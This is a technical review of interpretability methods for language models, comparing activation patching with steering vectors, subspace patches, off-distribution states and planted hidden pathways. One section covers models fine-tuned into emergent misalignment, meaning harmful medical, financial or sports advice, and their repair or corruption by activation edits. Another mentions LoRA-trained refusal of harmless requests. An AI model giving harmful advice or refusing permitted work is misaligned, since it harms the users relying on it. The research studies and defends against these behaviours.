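The reference patch was bound to succeed because it includes the last layer's activation at the position from which the model predicts the answer. The donor's answer ranked above the alternative on all 64 prompts in both models, but, as Shih and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that patching works at any particular earlier layer. The reference patch therefore can't serve as a positive control for the one-layer patch, though it does set a reasonable scale because it approximates the gap between donor and recipient.

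The patch may have failed because it was applied too early in the model. The function vectors combine the outputs of three attention heads in layers 16–18 of Qwen and one head in layer 13 of Llama. The patches were at layers 7 and 8, so the donor's activation could not yet contain anything from these heads. After the patch, the heads run in the recipient, where the examples are still paired with the wrong answers, so they would probably not write the right task into the last token's activation. Adding the function vector avoids this problem because it supplies an average of the heads' output from correct prompts.

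The early patch would therefore fail even if the model depended on the state that the function vector approximates. The steering was still unnatural, because the team multiplied the vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, which made them far too large even compared with what the heads normally write. But comparing them with the donor's activation at layer 7 or 8 makes them look more extreme than a comparison at a later layer probably would.

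Other work suggests that adding and replacing work best at different depths. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that added function vectors work steadily in early layers, peak about a third of the way through the network, and then quickly lose their effect. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) finds that task information is complete in the middle layers, and that the last layers re-encode it to predict the next token. A layer chosen because adding a vector works there may therefore be too early for replacing activations.

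Copying the last token's activation from a prompt with worked examples into a prompt without any can restore the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tested this in Gemma 3 models and found the highest accuracy when patching middle layers. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, activations from prompts with more examples worked better. The other two tasks required counting, and on those the patch recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model achieved with 32 examples. Patching most other tokens that mark the prompt's format did not transfer the task well, although a classifier could identify the task from their activations.

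These recipients contained no examples, so later layers had no wrong pairings to read. The one-layer patch on Shih and colleagues' prompts may have failed because it came too early. Repeating it at every layer, especially after layer 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, would test this. If it failed at every layer except the last few, the task might be spread over several tokens, and the next step would be to patch the examples' positions as well.

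### Taking the vector out again

Shih and colleagues also tested how long the added vector must remain for its effect to persist. They added it at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later layer. If the model had already computed its own task state from the vector by then, the effect should survive the subtraction.

This experiment used seven working vectors in each model, from four language tasks. In all 14 cases, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when subtraction occurred at layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. By those layers, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer, so the experiment gives no evidence of an early, self-sustaining task state.

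The result is compatible with the model using the vector in a fairly ordinary way. The vector imitates the output of heads in the middle of the network, so it might remain in the residual stream until it reaches the layers that normally use that output. Subtracting it earlier would remove it before any layer had used it. The subtraction could also overshoot if intervening layers had already cancelled part of the vector, because removing its full length would then push the activation in the opposite direction.

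Adding the vector after the last layer had almost no effect (−0.032 in Qwen and 0.057 in Llama), so the vector works through processing by later layers rather than by directly raising the answer's logit. The paper treats this set of results as supplementary because another condition in the set narrowly missed a numerical tolerance.

The label-remapping test asks whether the vector acts as a general signal for the correct answer. The researchers kept the underlying task but had the model answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and switched which label meant the correct answer. For each version, they measured how much steering changed the margin of label 0 over label 1. Call the change *g*₀ when label 0 is correct and *g*₁ when label 1 is correct. Then

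effect that follows the correct answer = (*g*₀ − *g*₁) ÷ 2

effect that stays with the label = (*g*₀ + *g*₁) ÷ 2

A signal for the correct answer would make the first quantity positive. It was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so steering made the models slightly less likely to choose the correct label. The second quantity was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Qwen in particular moved towards label 1 regardless of what the label meant, much as the NormBank directions moved models towards particular letters.

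This rules out a signal that means "correct" in any format. It is a harsher test of whether the vector represents the task, because a vector for the past tense might promote past-tense verbs, which wouldn't help when the only permitted answers are labels. The register edit passed a more suitable test, in which the required output changed but its format stayed the same.

### Donors from another model

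The donor activation can also come from a different model processing the same prompt. Researchers use this to study fine-tuning, by copying activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both models process the same tokens in the same positions and only their weights differ, so a patch can show where in the computation the effects of training become important. As *Weight Patching* (2026) notes, this is different from identifying which weights produced those effects.

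In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three models of up to eight billion parameters on 12 behaviours using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They then copied the keys and values stored for earlier tokens between the base and fine-tuned models. Copying into the base model tested whether these stored states were enough to produce the behaviour, and copying into the fine-tuned model tested whether it needed its own.

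For most habits and dispositions, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, the stored states were both sufficient and necessary. For abilities such as extracting structured records from text, they were mostly neither, which suggests that the fine-tuned weights have their effect while the model writes the answer. Two cases were mixed. Copying the stored states gave the base Llama model the habit of reasoning step by step, but the fine-tuned model kept the habit without its own stored states. Qwen's misaligned behaviour needed the prompt's stored states, but copying all of them except the last token's did not produce it in the base model.

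The result for the last token shows that a cross-model patch can easily miss its target. *Represented but misread* has a similar example from OLMo 2. Copying the fine-tuned model's states at the tokens of a text left the base model's score between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tested, close to its unpatched score of −0.12. Copying the states at the tokens after the text moved the score to −0.50 at layer 12, the same as the fine-tuned model's score.

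Replacing activations can disrupt a model even when the prompts match. When Loos and Eberle copied the base model's states into models fine-tuned to parse sentences, and kept doing so for each generated token, between 17% and 41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition. Most of their other patches left the text coherent.

### Repairing a model and corrupting one

An exploratory experiment tried both kinds of edit on a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. A search over 1,008 attention heads and MLP slices selected 17 heads in layers 12–19. Replacing those heads' outputs with the original model's outputs on the same question produced safe answers to 27 of 36 new questions, according to an AI judge, compared with 3 for the unedited fine-tuned model and 30 for the original. Removing a single mean-difference direction instead produced only 10 safe answers.

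The head patch also raised the average margin on a set of non-medical science questions by 4.3, whereas replacing 17 random units raised it by 0.2. Part of the medical improvement may therefore reflect a broader shift towards the original model's answers. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%, so the patch did not visibly damage the model.

The next step was to try to make the original model worse by adding the direction at layer 15. The table compares the margin between safe and unsafe options on multiple-choice questions with the quality of 15 written answers.

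| Edit to the original model | Margin | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +25.1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the direction | −0.2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Add a random vector of the same length | +19.9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The margin greatly overstated the direction's effect on written answers. Judged by the margin alone, the direction looks highly specific and almost completely effective. But a margin near zero means that the model favors neither option on a multiple-choice question, and such a model can still write good advice. The difference between 9 and 12 safe answers could easily be chance with only 15 questions and one random seed, but these figures don't show that the direction is harmless.

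The experiment repaired the bad model by replacing 17 heads chosen by their effect on medical questions, but it tried to corrupt the original model by adding one average direction at one layer. The results suggest that a model is easier to repair than to corrupt, but these two edits are not comparable. A fair comparison would also copy the bad model's heads into the original model, which the experiment did not do.

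Loos and Eberle tried a different kind of reverse patch, which partly worked. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and tested it for emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. When they replaced the base model's states with the fine-tuned model's stored states for both the prompt and the generated tokens, the base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Replacement can therefore produce this sort of behaviour in a clean model, at least when it covers many tokens and layers.

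Haseeb and Tahir (2026) test the repair with better controls in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each model, they replaced the outputs of five selected heads with the base model's, and compared this with doing the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Each figure for the selected heads covers 144 answers, 16 to each of nine prompts.

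| Training data | Misaligned answers, unedited | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads outperformed every random set in all three models, without making the answers less coherent. For the medical model, though, the random sets account for about a third of the fall from 38.9% to 22.9%.

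Haseeb and Tahir chose these heads because their outputs moved the activation towards a mean-difference direction for misalignment. When they added that direction, misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the financial one, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports one. The two interventions gave consistent results, since replacing the heads weakened the behaviour and adding the direction strengthened it. But both were tested in models that already had the behaviour, so neither test shows that the direction could create it in the base model. The paper reports no random-vector control for the steering.

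A further experiment used one misaligned model as the donor for another. The researchers compared the donor's outputs with the base model's at the three heads that all the models' selections had in common. On fixed pairs of good and bad responses, the donor's outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads. The donor was also a foreign model, so this result makes it less likely that the base model's activations had an effect only because they came from a different model.

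### When both interventions seem to agree

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the two interventions on a larger set of 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Nadaf built a mean-difference direction for each of eight wordings of every task by contrasting prompts with and without worked examples.

The patching experiment moved residual-stream activations between two runs, one steered with a vector from the right wording and the other with a vector from another wording. The score is the share of patched outputs that give the correct answer at the best-scoring layer. Forming the past tense scored at least 99% in five of the six models. Reversing a word and reversing a sentence's sentiment, which Nadaf had expected to be hard, scored zero wherever the study tested them. Nadaf concludes that patching confirms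 which tasks are easy or hard to steer.

The agreement is clearest at these extremes. The table shows nine tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Accuracy with steering | Best recovery from patching |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.89 | at least 0.99 |
| Plural | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0 |
| Antonym | 0.74 | at least 0.99 |
| Capital of a country | 0.67 | 0.87 |
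| Capital letters | 0.41 | 0 |
| Synonym | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Colour of an object | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| First letter | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Over these nine tasks, the two columns correlate at only about 0.1. Translation into Spanish has the third-highest steering accuracy but no recovery at all. It is hard to infer from that zero where the model does the translation, because patching the answer position at the last layer should reproduce the donor's next token on any task. Zero recovery throughout suggests instead that the donor runs did not produce correct answers or that the scoring missed them.

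Even a strong correlation would not have shown that steering recreates a natural task state. Both runs already contained an added vector, so a patch could succeed by carrying that vector from one run to the other. Nadaf also patched only where steering had achieved more than 10% accuracy. This makes agreement more likely, because it excludes most cases where replacement might work but steering fails. Donor runs with worked examples and no added vector would give a more independent comparison.

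### Interpreting the four possible outcomes

Each outcome has several possible explanations, and the most useful next experiment is one whose result would depend on which explanation is correct. The table applies only if the successful edits have already passed the controls for disruption.

| Outcome | Explanations to consider | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | Both change the same variable, or each reaches the answer by a different route | Remove the steering direction from the donor's difference and patch in the rest |
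| Only replacement works | The information lies in several directions or varies between prompts; the vector is wrong or too weak; the patch copies an answer | Patch in a few directions at a time, and use donors whose answers differ |
| Only addition works | The state forms later or lies at other tokens; the vector exceeds any natural change; it favours an answer or label | Patch at every layer and at more tokens; give both edits the same length; change the answer format |
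| Neither works | The site does not matter; other tokens restore the original value; the two runs barely differ there | Patch several sites at once, and check the donor's own output |

When both interventions work, the proposed test shows whether they depend on the same part of the activation. If the donor patch stops working without the steering direction, the patch depends on something in that direction. If it still works, something else in the donor activation can also produce the answer. Where the task allows it, a stronger test is to change what the model must do next, as Shih and colleagues did with the moves. The answer should then change if the edit changes a variable, but not if it pushes the model towards a particular answer.

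If replacing activations works but adding an averaged direction doesn't, the averaging may have lost information specific to each donor. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows how much the choice of directions can matter. Copying a fine-tuned model's activation into its base model within one plane of interest raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying it along the main directions in which the two models' activations differed raised accuracy to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to recover more than 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A failed single-direction edit is therefore weak evidence that a small edit can't work. A researcher can add more directions until the effect appears, checking at each step that the patch isn't just copying the donor's answer.

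If only addition works, the researcher can start with the length comparison from Shih and colleagues' experiment, because it reuses existing activations. If the stretched donor difference works, as in Qwen, length may explain the disagreement. If it fails, as in Llama, the steering vector contains something that the donor lacks at that site. The researcher can then patch at later layers to see whether it appears in the donor there. If no single-site patch works before the layers where the model's answer is nearly fixed, the task may be spread over several tokens, or the vector may work through a route that the model does not normally use.

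When neither replacing nor adding works, the first thing to check is whether the donor run shows the behaviour, since otherwise there is nothing to transfer. If it does, patching more tokens can reveal information stored in several places. But for the abilities in Loos and Eberle's study, even copying the stored states of every earlier token often failed, because the base model still had to generate the answer with its own weights.

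## Do these interventions put the model in states it never reaches, and does it matter?

An internal state is off-distribution if the model does not reach it on ordinary inputs. When a patch replaces a full activation, the new vector is natural at its own site because the model computed it in the donor run, but it may never occur alongside the recipient's other activations. Adding a direction can create a vector that no input would produce even at that site. So can a subspace patch, which combines part of one natural activation with part of another.

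Unnatural states matter because researchers usually want to learn what the model does on ordinary inputs. If an edit produces the expected answer only because an unnatural state made later layers behave in a new way, researchers learn little about the model's usual mechanism.

### Mixing two natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a simple case to prove that mixing natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on zero. One natural activation lies at the right edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the right-hand activation into the top one gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

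√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, well outside the disc. Activations closer to the centre can mix safely. For example, (0.5r, 0) and (0, 0.5r) give a point only 0.71r from the centre.

The same problem affects almost every other shape. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes contains every mixture of its points, because each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Any other convex shape lacks some combinations, and a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually create one of them. Rotating the coordinates first, as a learned subspace patch does, helps only if the new axes line up with a box. No rotation helps with a disc, because it looks the same from every angle.

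Treating a layer's activations at all token positions as one long vector extends the argument to full patches. Replacing the activation at one position copies some coordinates of that vector from the donor and keeps the rest from the recipient. The mixture would always be natural only if any activation at one position could occur with any activations at the others. But each position in a transformer draws on earlier ones, so an activation at the last token that reflects the Eiffel Tower does not ordinarily follow a sentence about the Colosseum.

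Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common edits move real activations from natural ones. They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set must travel to match another set. They added mean differences to activations in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replaced 2,000 layer-25 activations in the same model with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and made 1,000 learned subspace patches in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. All three sets of edited activations were further from natural activations than two natural samples were from each other. The comparison did not include full patches, which use only natural vectors at the patched site.

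These distances show that departures from natural activations are common, but not whether later layers respond to them. The team does not conclude that the three methods are invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it makes no difference to the computation under study. For example, later layers of the toy model in earlier sections do not use its third coordinate, so any value there is harmless. A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. It is also pernicious if it changes the model's behaviour only in contexts that the researcher did not test.

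Whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim it is used to support. An edit that works through a hidden pathway can still control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally produces the output that way.

Grant and colleagues give an example in which adding a mean difference activates a hidden pathway. Each activation has four coordinates, (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

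unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

A unit outputs zero when its formula gives a negative number. The network returns A if the three outputs sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
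| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the vector to either B activation changes the answer to A, but in the fifth row the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers would judge both edits equally successful. Replacing either B activation with a real A activation would produce the answer A through the usual units.

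The example is contrived in that the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a sum of 0, so the network would classify it as B. Adding a mean difference moves activations towards a class average, so it should be safer where averages of natural activations behave like typical members of the class.

Grant and colleagues then add a third possible answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. On unedited inputs, the network outputs C only if the signal exceeds 1.25. After the edit in the fifth row, unit 3 also contributes to C, so a signal above 0.75 is enough. The edit would appear to have no side effects if the researcher tested it only in contexts with signals below 0.75.

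### A subspace patch through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe how a subspace patch can succeed in a component that plays no part in the task. The patch combines two perpendicular directions. One, called disconnected, differs between donor and recipient but has no effect on later computation. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

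The geometry fits in two dimensions, with the disconnected direction horizontal and the dormant one vertical. The component's contribution to the answer is simply the vertical coordinate. The recipient is (−1, 0) and the donor is (1, 0), so both contribute 0. Now patch along the diagonal, *u* = (1, 1)/√2. The recipient's value along *u* is −1/√2 and the donor's is 1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is therefore

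(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the contribution rises to 1.

| Edit | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along the disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along the dormant direction | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The horizontal difference between the runs determines the size of the patch. Patching along the diagonal turns half of that difference into vertical movement, which produces a vertical value of 1 that neither run had.

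MLPs contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the earlier task in which the model must supply the name that has appeared only once. They used gradient descent to find two directions that encode whether the repeated name comes first or second. One is in the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other is in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin for the correct name (100% removes it completely) and how often the patch flipped the answer.

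| What the patch replaces | MLP: margin removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: margin removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction removed almost half the margin, although replacing the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect the output by itself, also eliminated most of the patch's effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Every direction there can affect some later component, so the team instead removed the part that has no direct effect on three heads known to copy the name.

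The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no information about names, so a successful patch of this kind is not evidence that the MLP learned to represent name position.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead. Everything that earlier components write at a token position passes through it, so a patch there cannot create a route that those components normally bypass.

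### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the term "illusion". They argue that networks often spread information across many units, and that natural activations will usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore. A correct direction can therefore have a disconnected part, and rejecting every direction that depends on such a part may rule out correct explanations. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

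They illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. An input *x* produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output, twice the second value plus the third, equals *x*. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as genuinely carrying *x* and the mixture as the illusion.

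Wu and colleagues apply the disconnected-part test to the third unit. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the direction fails the test even though it is obviously correct.

That figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is only 0.45. A subspace patch normally uses a direction of length one. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, so none of the effect is lost. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, according to which rescaling would increase the loss.

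Rescaling does not fix the test in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction then passes too. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that same direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. We therefore cannot tell from the toy network whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP is better suited to the test, because up to 768 dimensions there affect the output.

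Both patches in the toy network also create unnatural states, because natural inputs always give the first and third hidden units equal values and the second a value of zero. The state (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the output ignores the first unit, but (3, 2, 1) uses the second unit, which is otherwise always zero. Makelov and colleagues accept that even this distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, even though different components appear to do different jobs.

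Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that answers correctly more than 90% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their replication, about 4% of answers flipped for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They add that a percentage change in the margin can exaggerate an effect. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

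The patch in the GPT-2 experiment removed roughly 1.6 logits from an average margin of about 3.5, so near-ties do not explain the result. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, and three effects of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

The criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL is more damaging. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search could therefore succeed by finding a direction that makes the model return the donor's answer for that pair but may not work for any other fact. According to the conference version, the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, where they tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

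The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what a successful patch reveals. Wu and colleagues think it reveals structure in the network. One version of this view is that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them.

Grant and colleagues give an example of cancellation. The output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, and in the model's normal states h₁ always equals h₂. The recipient (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. This matches the donor's output, although h₃ and h₄, which normally determine the output, have not changed. A full patch would keep h₁ and h₂ equal, so they would still cancel.

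Makelov and colleagues doubt that such cancellation explains their results, because it would have to occur in almost every MLP between two communicating components. Their result with random weights supports this doubt and is strong evidence against using the MLP patch to explain how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. The patch may still be a valid way to influence that choice.

### Planting hidden pathways

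In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which successful edits rely on a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations of model, task, site and pathway. In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

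Each planted unit reads one direction in the input to a later MLP. It fires only if the value along that direction exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by at least a small margin, so the pathways stay inactive until an edit pushes the model beyond its usual range. The researchers can switch the pathways off, so they know which successes depend on them. A wrong-mechanism success is an edit that produces the donor's answer only when the pathways are on.

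The pathways that are easier to see use new units, take over one existing neuron, or spread their effect over 64 neurons. All of these push individual neurons outside their normal ranges. The hardest type to see spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations at the edited site could identify wrong-mechanism successes. They measured each method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it gives a wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the method tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious.

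On the gender task, we can compare successes by their distance to the nearest natural activation and to the local pattern of natural activations. These two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

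Their alternative looks for unusual activity after the edit:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Apply the edit and record the model's answer and margin.
3. Apply the edit again, but force each later neuron into its normal range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each one receives the corrected output of the previous ones.
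4. Divide the margin lost in step 3 by the median margin on ordinary prompts.

Suppose the median margin is 4. An edit produces the donor's answer with a margin of 3, and clamping the neurons lowers the margin to −2. The lost margin is 5, so the score is 5/4 = 1.25. The answer therefore depended on activity that the model does not normally show when it gives that answer. If an edit changes only directions that do not affect later layers, the score is 0.

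The table gives AUROCs on the gender task. The version in the last column first moves each layer's activation towards similar natural activations, which can correct unusual combinations of neurons.

| Model | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Moving towards natural activations, then clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
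| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across both tasks, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway was visible in single neurons. These high scores are partly a result of the test's design. When the pathway consists of new units that are always silent on ordinary prompts, clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and their results depend heavily on the model and task. The exact scores are also unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor lowered the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76.

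Grant and colleagues proposed another test, which isolates the unnatural part of an edited activation and adds it to other natural activations to see whether the output changes. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so it was not reliable either.

The benchmark also shows how easily a search can find a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the donor's answer in models with visible pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes relied mainly on the planted units. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Gradient descent favors any direction that changes the answer, regardless of which pathway produces the change.

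### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often similar pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the original models, adding the name task in three of the four. They counted the successful edits that scored above 1, meaning that they lost more than a typical natural margin when clamped. The table gives the highest percentage for any combination of model and task.

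| Edit | Highest share of successes with a score above 1 |
|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0.0% |
| Adding a mean difference | 0.2% |
| Patching along a learned direction | 0.8% |

The 0.8% occurred in GPT-2, and none of these edits produced any such cases in Qwen2.5-7B. These rates are reassuring, but the test can miss many wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of those through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss effects that pass through attention or occur at other positions, where a full patch is most likely to conflict with its context.

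In a more demanding experiment, Liu and Chen excluded the direction that an ordinary search had found, along with one or more of the main directions in which natural activations vary, then searched for another direction that would still change the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, the search succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

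Qwen gave a different result on the agreement task. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1, and with four excluded, 47 of 155 did. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these scores above 1 came from edits to the final token at layer 20. Full patches and mean-difference edits produced none there. The neurons involved are active on ordinary inputs, but the edits pushed them outside their normal ranges.

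The suspicious Qwen edits were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as full patches at the same site. Distance therefore helped distinguish the suspicious edits here, although it failed in the benchmark. Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because later layers can react to the clamping itself, which can make an edit look more dependent on unusual activity than it is.

### Choosing between replacing and adding

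These results do not show that adding a mean difference uses hidden pathways more often than full replacement does. The rates in unmodified models were at most 0.2% and 0.0%, respectively, on tasks with simple two-way contrasts. Liu and Chen also used both edits in the models with planted pathways, but they do not report the rate of wrong-mechanism success separately for each edit. Those rates would give the most direct comparison, because the benchmark already labels every edit.

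In these experiments, searching for a direction by its effect on the output was riskier than adding a vector. An averaged direction is computed from the activations alone, without an optimiser that could find a shortcut. Some of the risk returns when researchers try many layers and strengths and keep the combination with the largest effect.

Adding a direction too strongly is a separate risk. Liu and Chen trained directions on unmodified models, then added them to models with planted pathways at up to four times the natural size of the change. With visible pathways, 31% to 77% of successes on the gender task relied mainly on the planted units. The researchers designed those units to fire outside the natural range, so these percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary models, but they show how a sound direction can work through the wrong mechanism when it is too strong. Limiting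 the edited value to the range seen on natural inputs reduces this risk.

Full replacement is a useful check on both addition and subspace patching because it adds no unnatural vector at the edited site. If a subspace patch works where a full patch fails, as in GPT-2's MLP, one possible explanation is a hidden pathway. Another is that the full patch also copies information that offsets the effect. In the first toy example, a correct subspace patch raised the output by 8, but the full patch raised it by only 1 because the donor's topic cancelled most of the increase. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing the disconnected part of the direction or by clamping later neurons to their normal ranges.

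Researchers can also discourage unnatural states during the search. Grant and colleagues penalise the distance between an edited activation and the average natural activation with the intended values. In a small artificial network, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. But Liu and Chen's results suggest that keeping activations close to natural ones at the edited site is not enough.

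Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers, testing this only in GPT-2. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they kept the penalty but barred the search from using the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps only when the search can reach the model's own mechanism.
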